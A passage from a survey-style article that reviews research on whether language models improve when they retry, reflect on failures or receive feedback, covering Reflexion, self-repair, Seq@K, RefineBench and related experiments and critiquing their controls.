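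SCoRe and unary feedback also train models to respond to a retry prompt in nearly opposite ways. In SCoRe, the model makes a second attempt whether its first answer was right or wrong, so it has to learn when to keep an answer. With unary feedback, Liu and colleagues' models saw "try again" only after wrong answers, and the tests could not show what happens when the phrase follows a right one. A model trained this way would probably abandon the right answer. One model can treat the same phrase as useful information that its answer was wrong, another as a prompt to check its answer, and a third as a reason to apologise and change its answer.

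A reasoning model may have corrected itself several times before an evaluator sees its first answer. It writes out a long chain of working before it answers, and its training rewards working that ends in a right answer, which often includes noticing a mistake and going back. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that adding self-correction methods gave reasoning models little further benefit and took a lot of time. DeepSeek-V3, which the paper counts as a reasoning model, stayed close to its original score on most tasks, although another, QwQ, improved on most of them. If a retry adds nothing, the model may be unable to correct itself, or it may have finished doing so before it answered.

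### Tests on recent models

The title of Huang and colleagues' paper, "Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet", is no longer true in general. Some recent models improve their reasoning when they review it without outside help, especially where answers are easy to check. But the strongest models gain little, and on many tasks revision still does more harm than good.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest improvements. It had five models review every answer they gave. One task was satisfiability, which asks for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. Such values can be very hard to find, but anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. On this task, review removed about two thirds of the errors on average and almost never made a correct answer wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy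 rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%.

On the open-ended part of BBEH, a set of difficult reasoning problems, Gemini 3 Pro rose only from 80.9% to 82.3%. It fixed about 9% of its wrong answers and spoiled about 0.5% of its right ones. The weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained more, from 38.2% to 43.4%, but was far less selective, fixing 24% of its wrong answers and spoiling 25% of its right ones. Its score still rose because it started with more wrong answers than right ones. A strong model's remaining errors also tend to be the hard ones. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a study by Li in which weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did.

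Some small gains in accuracy don't seem to come from correction. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 11.0% to 13.5% while abandoning more than three quarters of its right answers. It seems to have replaced one set of guesses with another. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained about one point on the same questions but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones.

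Stav and colleagues did not compare review with majority voting or other uses of repeated sampling, so the comparison that Kamoi and colleagues asked for is still missing. On satisfiability problems, a model that made two fresh attempts and checked both might do as well as one that revised its first. The results show that a second pass can help, but not how much the model gained from seeing its earlier answer.

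Zhang's tests of 29 open-weight models gave less favourable results. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a causal-reasoning benchmark. In a separate comparison of five review prompts on BoolQ, all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral prompt lowered it least, and the more forcefully a prompt urged the model to change its answer, the more right answers the model lost for each wrong one it fixed.

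Several of the largest recent gains start from suspiciously low scores. In Zhang's tests, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but 17.4% is very poor for such a model. In Tie and colleagues' study, Self-Refine raised the average on GPQA, a science test, from 18.6% to 40.7%, but GPQA normally offers four options, so guessing would score 25%. Weak first prompts, answers cut short or faulty marking could all produce such low starting scores. A second attempt that only fixed the format would then look like better reasoning.

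Even a result of no change can be misleading for reasoning models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small Microsoft model, went from 1,220 right answers on GSM8K to 1,216 after revision, correcting 27 wrong answers and changing 31 right ones to wrong. But Zhang had limited the length of its working, and about half of its first attempts hit the limit before they finished. The newest models in any of these studies date from late 2025 and early 2026, and later models may respond to "try again" quite differently.

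## Reflexion and other loops that learn from failure

An agent that has acted in an environment has a record of what it tried and what happened, while a model that only rereads its own answer has no new information. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) proposed turning that record into written advice for the next attempt. The model's weights stay the same, so whatever it learns has to fit in its prompt. Researchers still use Reflexion as a standard comparison for agents that learn from experience, but they disagree about how much of its gain comes from the advice rather than from trying again.

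The loop starts when an *actor*, a language model with or without tools, attempts the task. An *evaluator* scores the attempt. If it failed, the scaffold calls a language model to write a *reflection*, a short explanation of what went wrong and what to do next time, based on the record of the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections. The actor then starts the task again with the stored reflections in its prompt, usually only the last one to three. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the actor runs out of attempts.

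In one of Shinn and colleagues' examples, an agent in a text-based house had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1, picked up the mug, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, ignored its own advice by taking the mug first, switched on the lamp and succeeded. The useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location, a fact about the house that the agent had learned during the failed attempt.

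### Where the outside information comes in

Shinn and colleagues tested three kinds of task, each with a different source of information about failure.

| Task | What signals a failure | Other outside information |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 134 household tasks | The environment reports success; a hand-written rule or a model call decides when the agent is stuck | What the agent sees in the house, which stays the same between attempts |
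| HotpotQA, 100 questions | An exact comparison with the known answer | The relevant passages in one version, a Wikipedia search tool in another |
| Short programs | Up to six tests that the model wrote itself | Results from running the code |

In ALFWorld, the rule restarted the agent if it kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With reflections, an agent built on GPT-3 solved 130 of the 134 tasks over 12 rounds of attempts. That was about 22 percentage points better than a control that restarted under the same rule but wrote no notes, and that stopped improving after six or seven rounds. This control is better than most because it had the same chances to retry. The comparison shows that carrying information between attempts helped, but not that reflecting did, since a plain list of where each object was might have worked as well.

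The HotpotQA loop used an oracle label, as did the self-correction studies whose gains vanished when Huang and colleagues removed the labels. GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% when it had the relevant passages, and from 39% to 51% when it had to search for them. The control without reflections also retried its failed questions but solved none, which is strange because a few lucky successes would be normal across dozens of questions at a temperature of 0.7. The control's attempts may have been nearly identical, which would make any method that changed the model's answer look better by comparison. Exact matching also rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so some of the gain may have come from rewording.

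For code, the model had no access to the benchmark's tests, so it wrote its own, ran its program against them, and reflected if any failed. Shinn and colleagues reported the result as pass@1 because the model submitted only one program in the end. It scored 91.0% on HumanEval, the Python problems that Chen and colleagues introduced with Codex, compared with 80.1% for GPT-4 alone. On 40 hard problems from the website LeetCode, the score rose from 7.5% to 15%, or from three problems to six.

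On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the score fell from 80.1% with a single attempt to 77.1% with the loop. Shinn and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that accepted wrong programs. Of the MBPP programs that passed the model's tests, 16.3% were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. But accepting a wrong program leaves the score unchanged, so the loop must also have broken some correct programs. The model's tests may have led to this, because 59% of the MBPP programs they rejected were correct, and the loop then told the model to fix them.

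### What the ablations compare

An *ablation* removes one part of a system to see what that part contributed. Shinn and colleagues ran one on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into Rust.

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, one attempt | 30 of 50 |
| Reflection without tests | 26 of 50 |
| Tests without reflection | 30 of 50 |
| Tests and reflection | 34 of 50 |

Without tests, the model had no signal to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked. With tests but no reflection, it did no better than a single attempt, and Shinn and colleagues concluded that trial and error without reflection does not work on hard programming tasks. A difference of four problems is weak evidence for that conclusion, because a second run could easily have changed the ranking.

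The comparison also omits the most obvious alternative, which is to ask GPT-4 for several new programs and use the same tests to choose among them. In the version without reflection, the model still revised its failed program using the test results. A similar ablation on HotpotQA found that reflections added 8 points beyond showing the model its previous attempt, but both conditions again had the model work from an earlier attempt.

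Reflexion also failed on WebShop, a simulated online shop. It did no better than plain retrying over four rounds, and the agent's notes were so unhelpful that Shinn and colleagues stopped the experiment. Reflection also didn't help StarChat-beta, a weak open model, which scored 26% on HumanEval with or without it.

### Fresh attempts at the same cost

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made the missing comparison between repairing failed programs and writing new ones. Its models wrote some programs, ran them against the full set of tests, explained each failure and wrote a repair. In the control, the models wrote the same total number of programs, but each was an independent attempt. Both methods stopped at the first program that passed every test, so they benefited equally from the tests.

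Whether repair beat independent attempts depended on how the budget was divided between first programs and repairs. On 300 problems from APPS, which range from introductory exercises to contest problems, GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once. Its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 independent attempts. When it wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 independent attempts. Writing more first programs helped more than repairing each one repeatedly, presumably because a more varied set was more likely to include a program that was nearly right.

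For a single task, repair is the better use of the next attempt only if a repaired program is more likely to pass than a new one. Olausson and colleagues found that problems whose programs are easy to repair also tend to be easy to solve from scratch, which makes it hard to predict when repair will be the better choice. Their main comparison does not count the text generated for the explanations, but the overall trends stayed the same when they counted all the generated text.

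Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made a similar point about whole agents in *AI Agents That Matter*. They ran published systems on HumanEval five times each and compared them with very simple loops. "Retry" ran GPT-4 up to five times at temperature 0, stopping when a program passed the example tests in the problem description. This can work because the model's output varies a little even at temperature 0. "Warming" did the same but raised the temperature in steps to 0.5. The table also includes LDB, which debugs a program by following its execution, and LATS, which searches through a tree of alternative solutions. All the systems used GPT-4, and the costs are for all 164 problems.

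| System | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Reflexion | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming matched the best agent at well under half the cost. Reflexion scored slightly below a single attempt. The gap was wider with an older version of GPT-4, where Reflexion scored 80.2% and a single attempt scored 86.5%.

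The comparison is a little unfair to Reflexion. The simple loops stopped when a program passed the example tests supplied with the problem, while Reflexion used tests the model had written. Some of the difference may therefore come from worse tests rather than from reflection. A single attempt also solved almost nine in ten problems, which left little room for any method to improve the results. Kapoor and colleagues leave open whether reflection helps on harder programming tasks.

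*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) removed the problem with the checker by using the same tests in every condition. Small coding models had up to eight retries at each of 378 MBPP problems. After a failure, they received either the original prompt again, the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the program with the test output, or all of that with an instruction to reflect before rewriting.

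A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 56.6% of the problems on its first attempt and 68.8% after retries with test output. It reached 74.9% when it started afresh each time, so the 12-point gain is not evidence that the feedback helped. Adding reflection to the test output left the score at 68.8% and used more than five times as much text as starting afresh. At 7 billion parameters, reflection scored 82.8% and fresh attempts 82.0%, effectively a tie, but reflection used 2.5 times as much text. The test output never helped significantly more than the bare notice of failure.

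Verma attributes this to the models copying themselves. When they could see their failed program, between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% for fresh attempts. Seeing the failed program, with only a notice that it was wrong, lowered performance by 13.8 points for the weakest model and 1.9 for the strongest. The harm may well disappear for larger models, but that wouldn't show that seeing the failed program helps them.

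Without tests, reflection has to rely on the model's own judgement. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Mirzaei (2026) gave small Qwen models mathematics problems without telling them whether their answers were correct, and compared several methods with a majority vote that used the same amount of generated text. When the smallest model ran Reflexion, it judged all its answers correct and never retried, so its Reflexion score measured only single attempts. Mirzaei then forced three rounds of reflection. On competition mathematics, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, scored 63.3% this way, compared with 66.7% for one attempt and 73.5% for voting.

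### When a failure has something to teach

Most of these results come from short, fully specified problems. The model learns little from a failed program that it could not have worked out from the problem description, and the tests add a few facts at most. But an agent in an unfamiliar house can't deduce where the lamp is. It has to look, and if it retries with no memory of the last attempt, it loses what it found. This is the best argument for reflection, and it fits the large gain on ALFWorld.

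*TIDE* (2026) supports the distinction, although it measures the effect of history within one run, not of notes passed between attempts. Its *Memory Index* compares an agent that sees its full history with the same agent restricted to the task and the latest observation. The underlying score is the share of tasks solved so far, averaged over the run, so solving tasks earlier raises it. History helped in WebShop, where an agent has to remember what it has seen. It made several models perform worse in FrozenLake, a grid puzzle whose whole board is always visible. Even where history helped, most of the benefit came from the last five turns.

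TIDE also measures how often an agent gets trapped in a *loop*, a series of actions that returns to an earlier state and that the agent then immediately repeats. On FrozenLake, loops took up 63.3% of Mistral-7B's actions and 0.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The paper reports that larger models in the same family consistently loop less, but in its own table Qwen3-30B looped more on FrozenLake than Qwen3-4B (37.7% against 32.0%). A looping agent uses up its budget without really trying anything new, so a longer run would be little evidence of what it could do with a fresh start.

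In the WebShop results, the record of a shopping trip helped agents during that trip, but the notes Reflexion wrote from such records did not help them on the next trip.

An experimenter can test whether the content of the evidence matters by corrupting it. *REFLEX* (2026) does this on Acrobot, a simulated two-jointed arm that must swing upright. A critic reads evidence of how earlier solutions behaved and advises the model that proposes new ones. With correct evidence, the system took an average of 5.5 model calls to reach the target. It took 9.5 with the evidence left blank, 10.3 with no critic and 14.7 with the evidence shuffled. Each condition had the same budget of calls, so extra attempts can't explain the difference. However, there were only ten runs per condition, and they varied a lot. Every run eventually reached the target, so correct evidence made the search faster but didn't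 solve anything the other versions couldn't.

A better-informed critic can also raise the success rate. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 people to explain why 40 of GPT-4's programs had failed. GPT-4's repairs passed 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. On the hardest problems, the figures were 14.7% and 3.7%. The human explanations almost never included code to copy, but they were more accurate. Of the 80 human explanations, 7 were obviously wrong, compared with 32 of GPT-4's 80. Some suggested a different approach to the whole problem, which makes them hints. The gain shows that GPT-4 could use good advice that it could not supply itself.

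### Do agents avoid mistakes they have already seen?

An agent that scores higher after reflection may have succeeded for some reason other than learning the lesson in its notes. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests directly whether the agent learned the lesson, using 1,821 recorded episodes in which the mistakes are labelled. The agent first processes an episode that contains a certain kind of mistake, then in some cases several episodes without it. It then takes over another recorded episode just before the same kind of mistake occurred. The *failure avoidance rate* is the share of cases in which the agent gets past that point without making the mistake.

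Reflexion barely changed the share of mistakes avoided on ALFWorld. With the open model Qwen3-32B, it avoided 16.1%, compared with 15.4% for an agent with no memory of earlier episodes. With GPT-4.1, it avoided 16.5%, while the agent without memory avoided 18.5%. Task scores were also close. Shinn and colleagues found a 22-point gain, but their agent returned to the same house repeatedly. In BenchTrace, only a third of the ALFWorld cases used the same episode for the lesson and the test, so knowing where one lamp stood was less likely to help.

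Other kinds of memory did better. MemRL, which stores past episodes and learns which ones are worth retrieving, raised GPT-4.1's avoidance rate on ALFWorld to 35.8% and its task score from 49.3% to 64.8%. On Jericho, a set of text adventure games, it raised the score but not the avoidance rate. Past experience can therefore help these models even where Reflexion's written notes do not.

One reason may be that the notes are often wrong. When Huang, Cheng and colleagues asked the two models to detect, locate and explain the failures in an episode, each got all three right less than 30% of the time. Agents avoided 48.5% of the single-step mistakes they had diagnosed correctly and 37.3% of the rest. The paper's figures imply that they avoided only about 21% when they had found the right place but the wrong cause, so a confident misdiagnosis may be worse than none. These are correlations, and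 mistakes that are easier to diagnose may also be easier to avoid. The automatic measure of avoidance was about 82% accurate when the researchers checked it.

Notes can also contain nothing useful. In a pilot for *ReFlect* (2026), a different system from Reflexion, two open models had to stop and reflect while working on 60 problems. A Qwen model changed course once after reflecting, from one wrong answer to another, and Llama-3.3-70B never did. Many of the reflections were boilerplate in which the model reported no problems and decided to continue.

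People may benefit more than models from reconsidering an answer without new evidence. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), human participants gained 6.0% on one reasoning task and 4.7% on another, while DeepSeek-R1 gained 0.6% on the first and lost 3.0% on the second. The paper's experiments with the GPT-5 series showed the same pattern.

Current agent research still uses Reflexion as a baseline, and one recent version could be adapted to include a good control. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 makes one attempt, a separate call to the model writes up to five sentences about the failure, and the agent tries again with that note in its prompt. If the call returns nothing, the second attempt is a plain retry. An evaluator could measure what the reflection adds by deliberately blanking the note in half the runs while keeping the number of attempts and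 the checker the same.

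## Experiments that vary only the feedback

To measure what a message adds, an experimenter can keep the model, the tasks, the checker and the number of attempts the same, and change only what the model receives after a failure. Yen and colleagues designed Seq@K for comparisons of this kind, and its definition differs from that of pass@K in one place. Let x be the prompt for a task, and let V(y) be 1 if the checker accepts attempt y and 0 if it rejects it. For a single task, both measures are the expected value of

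max(V(y1), V(y2), ..., V(yK))

which is 1 if at least one of the K attempts succeeds. Under pass@K, the model draws every attempt from the same distribution, π(y | x). Under Seq@K, it draws each attempt from π(y | x, H), where the history H contains all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. If H were always empty, the two scores would be equal.

Yen and colleagues used three kinds of feedback: a bare verdict; the checker's output, such as the failed tests or a list of unmet requirements; and a critique by a language model. Only in some runs was the critiquing model given the *rubric*, the list of requirements used for marking. The study covers 16 models and seven benchmarks, with at most ten models tested on each benchmark.

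### Critics with and without the rubric

The cleanest comparison uses a set of specialist tasks called domain knowledge reasoning (DKR). In one task, the model reviews a podcast for ethical and safety problems, and another model marks the review against 18 requirements. Five models had up to five attempts at each of 30 tasks. Yen and colleagues took the requirements that the first attempt failed and counted how many the best attempt met.

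| What the model received before each new attempt | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| The original task only | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a verdict | 34.4% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques written without the rubric | 36.8% |
| Its earlier answers and critiques written with the rubric | 73.8% |

Independent attempts, which received no feedback, repaired half as many requirements as the informed critic did. A model that misses a requirement once may meet it the next time by chance, and counting the best of five attempts includes those chance successes. An experimenter who had tested only the informed critic might have credited it with the full 73.8%.

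The verdict's repair rate was 2.1 points lower than that of independent attempts, with a 95% interval from 11.5 points lower to 5.8 points higher, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Critiques written without the rubric made no difference on average. They seemed to help Gemini 3 Flash (42.0%, against 30.8% for independent attempts) and to hurt Claude Opus 4.7 (26.0% against 37.2%), but with 30 tasks per model those differences may be noise.

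The comparison between the two critics is imperfectly controlled because, for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, the informed critic gave direct instructions while the uninformed one asked questions. But the other three models received questions from both critics, and their repair rates still rose from 31–44% with the uninformed critic to 70–75% with the informed one. Knowledge of the rubric therefore explains most of the gain.

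A question can reveal much of that knowledge. In the podcast task, the informed critic asked whether the review's labels matched "the expected three-level scheme". The model still has to fix the labels, but it learns from the question which of the 18 requirements the review may have failed.

Meeting every requirement at once is much harder than repairing some of them. The five models fully solved 3% to 13% of the DKR tasks within five independent attempts, and 27% to 50% with informed critics. Bare verdicts raised the full-success rate by an average of only one percentage point across six models.

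### What a verdict adds in coding

A verdict helped more in coding, but only for some models. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models solved within five attempts, averaged over three runs. MBPP Pro and HumanEval Pro are harder versions of MBPP and HumanEval. After Yen and colleagues removed the defective tasks, 45 remained in MBPP Pro and 40 in HumanEval Pro.

| Model and benchmark | Independent attempts | Verdicts | Failed tests shown |
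|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, MBPP Pro | 63.7 | 80.7 | 98.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, MBPP Pro | 52.6 | 62.2 | 97.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, MBPP Pro | 59.3 | 58.5 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, MBPP Pro | 45.2 | 48.1 | 67.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6, HumanEval Pro | 35.8 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HumanEval Pro | 25.0 | 33.3 | 89.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, HumanEval Pro | 34.2 | 37.5 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash, HumanEval Pro | 32.5 | 32.5 | 45.8 |

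Verdicts raised Sonnet's scores to 17 and 26 points above pass@5. They changed DeepSeek's and Qwen's scores by at most 3.3 points, and the change for Gemini 3 Flash was in between. Yen and colleagues attribute Sonnet's gain to its ability to work out on its own why a program failed.

That explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. When the model receives verdicts, it also sees its earlier programs, which it doesn't see in independent attempts. Sonnet may have done better because it learned that a program had failed, because it could avoid writing the same program again, or both. Showing the model its earlier programs without any verdict would have separated these effects.

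Qwen resubmitted exactly the same program in 48% of its retries, which was bound to fail the same tests. DeepSeek did this in 6% of its retries, and Sonnet and Gemini never did. Repetition can't fully explain small gains, because DeepSeek usually changed its program and still gained almost nothing from verdicts.

The failed tests helped every model, and on HumanEval Pro they raised Sonnet's score from a pass@5 of 35.8% to 97.5%. A gain that large suggests that the tests were filling gaps in the task descriptions. They included expected outputs, which show what an ambiguous problem was meant to ask for. Yen and colleagues warn that defects may remain even after their screening. Some of the gain may therefore reflect a better description of the task rather than better programming.

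*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* includes a no-feedback condition, which the Seq@K comparison lacks. Models worked on each problem for up to 20 rounds, and in this condition they saw their earlier answers but weren't told whether any were right. The paper reports the accuracy of the best round, averaged over the models. On the coding part of LiveBench, models scored 60.2% without feedback, 71.7% with a pass-or-fail signal from the tests and 75.8% with fuller test results, so the pass-or-fail signal accounted for about three quarters of the gain from feedback. On LiveCodeBench, another coding benchmark, the corresponding scores were 72.6%, 72.9% and 74.5%, so the pass-or-fail signal added only 0.3 points.

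Even this control doesn't show exactly what the models learned from a verdict. Some of the gain on LiveBench may come from the models keeping programs that had passed rather than finding new ones.

On GPQA, the four-option science test, the average score was 80.0% without feedback and 99.5% with verdicts, but 20 rounds are more than enough to eliminate the three wrong options. DKR answers are long written pieces with many possible faults, so a verdict helps far less there. The studies disagree about how much verdicts help largely because their tasks differ in this way.

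### Verdicts that are always the same

A verdict gives the model information about its answer and also puts pressure on it to think again. An experimenter can separate these effects by sending the same verdict after every answer, right or wrong. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* describes such a test with two OpenAI models. The model was always told that its answer was incorrect in one group of runs and correct in another. The table gives the accuracy in the best of 20 rounds. AIME 2025 is a set of 30 competition mathematics problems.

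| Feedback | GPT-5 mini, AIME | o4-mini, AIME | GPT-5 mini, GPQA | o4-mini, GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own critique | 93.3 | 91.1 | 79.9 | 78.8 |
| Always "incorrect" | 91.7 | 83.3 | 79.3 | 72.7 |
| Always "correct" | 90.0 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 75.8 |

On AIME, both models scored higher when they were always told "incorrect" than when they were always told "correct". On GPQA, o4-mini scored lower with "incorrect", and GPT-5 mini scored the same with either message. Neither false message gave a higher score than the model's own critique. The paper argues that constant criticism can help by making a model check its work, while constant praise makes it overconfident, which the GPQA results don't support.

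GPT-5 mini scored 93.0% on AIME with true verdicts and 91.7% when the verdict was always "incorrect". The difference of 1.3 points is less than half a question, so the truth of the verdict hardly mattered here. But the model was already solving almost every problem, which left true verdicts little to improve. On GPQA the gap between constant and true verdicts is far larger, since true verdicts brought the average across models close to 100%.

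Scoring only the best of 20 rounds may understate the harm of false feedback, because it ignores any round in which the model abandoned correct answers. If the best round came early, its score doesn't reflect the effect of 15 more false messages. That may be why these results look mild beside those for "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!", where researchers scored the reply to a single challenge and found large losses.

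The false messages may also have produced more varied answers. When the researchers took a majority vote over GPT-5 mini's attempts on GPQA under constant "incorrect" feedback, accuracy rose from 79.3% to 82.8%. A vote over its self-critique attempts gave 80.4%. The two votes differ by only about five questions out of 198. This is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that an uninformative message can act as a request for another sample.

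### Showing the marking criteria

A model can also fail because it hasn't been given the marking criteria. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including mathematics and essays in law and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions, and an answer passes only if the marker, GPT-4.1, answers yes to all of them.

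In the condition without feedback, 34 models could revise their answers for up to five turns or stop when they were satisfied. Hardly any improved, and the highest scorer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rose only from 29.5% to 31.3%. In the guided condition, the models received the checklist items that their last answer had failed. Claude Opus 4.1 rose from 18.7% to 98.4%, while Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, rose from 1.4% to 30.1%.

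Those guided scores reflect two kinds of information. From a failed item, the model learns what a good answer should contain and that its own answer lacks it. Lee and colleagues separated these kinds of information for two models by showing them the whole checklist without marking the failed items.

| Condition after five turns | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 31.3% | 4.6% |
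| Whole checklist | 75.8% | 48.2% |
| Failed items only | 94.7% | 69.7% |

The criteria alone raised both scores by about 44 points. Learning which items had failed added another 19 points for Gemini and 22 for Llama. About two thirds of the benefit of guided feedback therefore came from information that doesn't depend on the model's answer. Lee and colleagues could have put the checklist in the original prompt, but the models saw it only after their first answer. Kamoi and colleagues warned about this kind of unfair comparison in their survey of self-correction.

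Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can make the changes but struggle to identify what needs changing. When the researchers revealed only half of the checklist items, the models fixed the faults those items covered and made little progress on the rest. Yen and colleagues' results suggest the same, since a critique was useful only when its writer knew the rubric.

Whether this counts as a weakness in the model depends on the criteria. A competent lawyer should know which issues an essay must discuss, so a model that needs a list of them lacks some of the lawyer's skill. Other criteria are closer to the marker's private preferences. In one of Yen and colleagues' tasks, a fitness coach for women had to refuse a request from a user who played on a men's team. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused but failed because the rubric required it to state explicitly that the user's gender was the reason. A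 low score on that item is weak evidence of poor coaching. Language models also wrote most of the RefineBench checklists from reference answers, so some items may reveal part of the answer.

The no-feedback condition in RefineBench doesn't measure how much another attempt helps, either. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 69.7% shorter after the first turn. In one example, it worked through several approaches to a probability problem on its first turn, but by the third it was mostly confirming that its existing solution looked consistent. A model that is mostly checking its earlier answer isn't really making another attempt. Lee and colleagues didn't include a condition with five fresh answers, so their results can't show how much independent attempts would have narrowed the gap.

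### Attempts that keep their progress

In Schepanowski and Ling's 8-puzzle experiments, every new attempt resumed from the last valid board, even in the control condition. They tested four models on 50 puzzles with three prompts. If a model failed a puzzle, it had up to three more attempts in each of three conditions.

- In *repeat*, the model received the current board as if it were a new puzzle, with no mention of a failure.
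- In *specific*, it also received the reason for the failure, such as the number of the tile that it had tried to move illegally.
- In *suggestive*, it received that reason and the length of the shortest solution from the current board.

GPT-5-Thinking made the largest gain. With a prompt that included worked examples of a simple search method, it solved 15 puzzles (30%) on its first attempts and 34 (68%) after suggestive feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini solved at most nine puzzles (18%). Both reached nine in the repeat condition, and Gemini also did so once with suggestive feedback. Llama-3.1-8B solved none in any condition.

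GPT-5-Thinking's 38-point gain includes the effects of extra attempts, saved progress and the explanation of the failure, as well as the hint. The effect of the hint alone is the difference between the suggestive and specific conditions, and the effect of the explanation is the difference between the specific and repeat conditions.

One of GPT-5-mini's runs shows how much the saved board can help. On its first attempt, the model made 13 legal moves and then an illegal one. The program removed the illegal move and returned the board as the legal moves had left it. The model made six more legal moves before its next mistake, and the program did the same again. On the third attempt, the model solved the puzzle in seven moves. The combined solution had 26 moves, but the model never had to keep track of more than 13 in a row. Losing track of the board was one of the main weaknesses Schepanowski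 and Ling set out to study.

More information didn't always help. GPT-5-Thinking's score rose with the level of feedback under two of the prompts but fell steadily under a third, which used worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5-mini's score also fell steadily under that prompt. With 50 puzzles, a few chance successes can change how the conditions rank. The 68% is the best of nine combinations of prompt and feedback for GPT-5-Thinking, so a repeat of the experiment would probably produce a somewhat lower figure.

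The hint may have worked by limiting the search rather than guiding it. Schepanowski and Ling included the length of the shortest solution partly to stop models from searching for too long, and attempts had a 30-minute limit. In one example, GPT-5-Thinking ran out of time on its first attempt, then produced a complete list of moves after learning that a 22-move solution existed, although the list contained a mistake. Its successful solutions with suggestive feedback averaged 49 moves, compared with 21 for the shortest solutions, so it was not using the number as an exact target.

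### Lists of valid actions

Ray and Goyal came closer to changing only one part of the message. They tested Llama-3.1-8B as well as Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, and added a fourth version of the error report, which listed the valid commands in prose. Their software, VeriHarness, allowed up to four calls for each of the 50 text adventure games. The table shows how many games each model won.

| Content of the error report | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
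|---|---|---|
| Plain error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location and rejected command, in labelled fields | 18 | 9 |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| Location, rejected command and valid commands, in labelled fields | 36 | 29 |

Success was 44 points higher with the fullest report than with the plain error for Qwen, and 42 points higher for Llama. The list of valid commands, which is the only difference between the two versions with labelled fields, accounts for 36 of those points for Qwen and 40 for Llama. The format hardly mattered, since the models won almost as many games when they got the same facts in prose.

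Extra calls helped little without the list of valid commands. With the plain error, Qwen won eight games on its first call and six more on its retries, while retries raised Llama's wins from six to eight. Ray and Goyal also allowed up to eight calls on a subset of 15 games. With the plain error, both models won the same number of games with eight calls as with four. With the valid commands, Llama went from nine wins to 11 and Qwen from 11 to 12.

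These runs always used the model's most probable output, so repeating the same prompt would have produced the same plan. Qwen also played 20 games three times each with some randomness in its output. It won 17 of 60 runs with the plain error and 44 of 60 with the list of valid commands. This confirms the effect of the list, but neither set of runs included fresh attempts without an error message, so the experiment can't compare the plain error with no feedback.

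Knowing where the error is seems to matter much less here than in RefineBench, where learning which items had failed added about 20 points. The studies measure different things, though. Even Ray and Goyal's plain error includes a location. A RefineBench item also describes what the answer lacks, while a command's position in a plan doesn't indicate what should replace it.

Findings conflict more sharply on lists of valid actions. In a separate experiment, Schepanowski and Ling gave their four models a list of all legal moves in the 8-puzzle before every move, and the models didn't solve a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier board in every run. In 68% of its runs, GPT-5-mini made legal moves until it reached the 50-move limit.

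Part of the explanation is that the lists are not equally useful. Ray and Goyal's games need only two correct steps, and the list may contain the winning command. An 8-puzzle position has two to four legal moves, and a typical puzzle needs about 20 good choices in a row. Knowing that a move is legal reveals very little about whether it leads to the solution.

The 8-puzzle experiment also required the models to return one move at a time instead of a whole solution. Each prompt contained the current board and the previous move but no earlier boards, so a model couldn't reliably avoid long loops. A run failed as soon as the model returned to a board it had already visited. Schepanowski and Ling interpret the result as a failure of planning. That may be right, but GPT-5-Thinking had solved 15 of the same puzzles when it could plan the whole route at once, so the lack of memory probably contributed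 to the failures.

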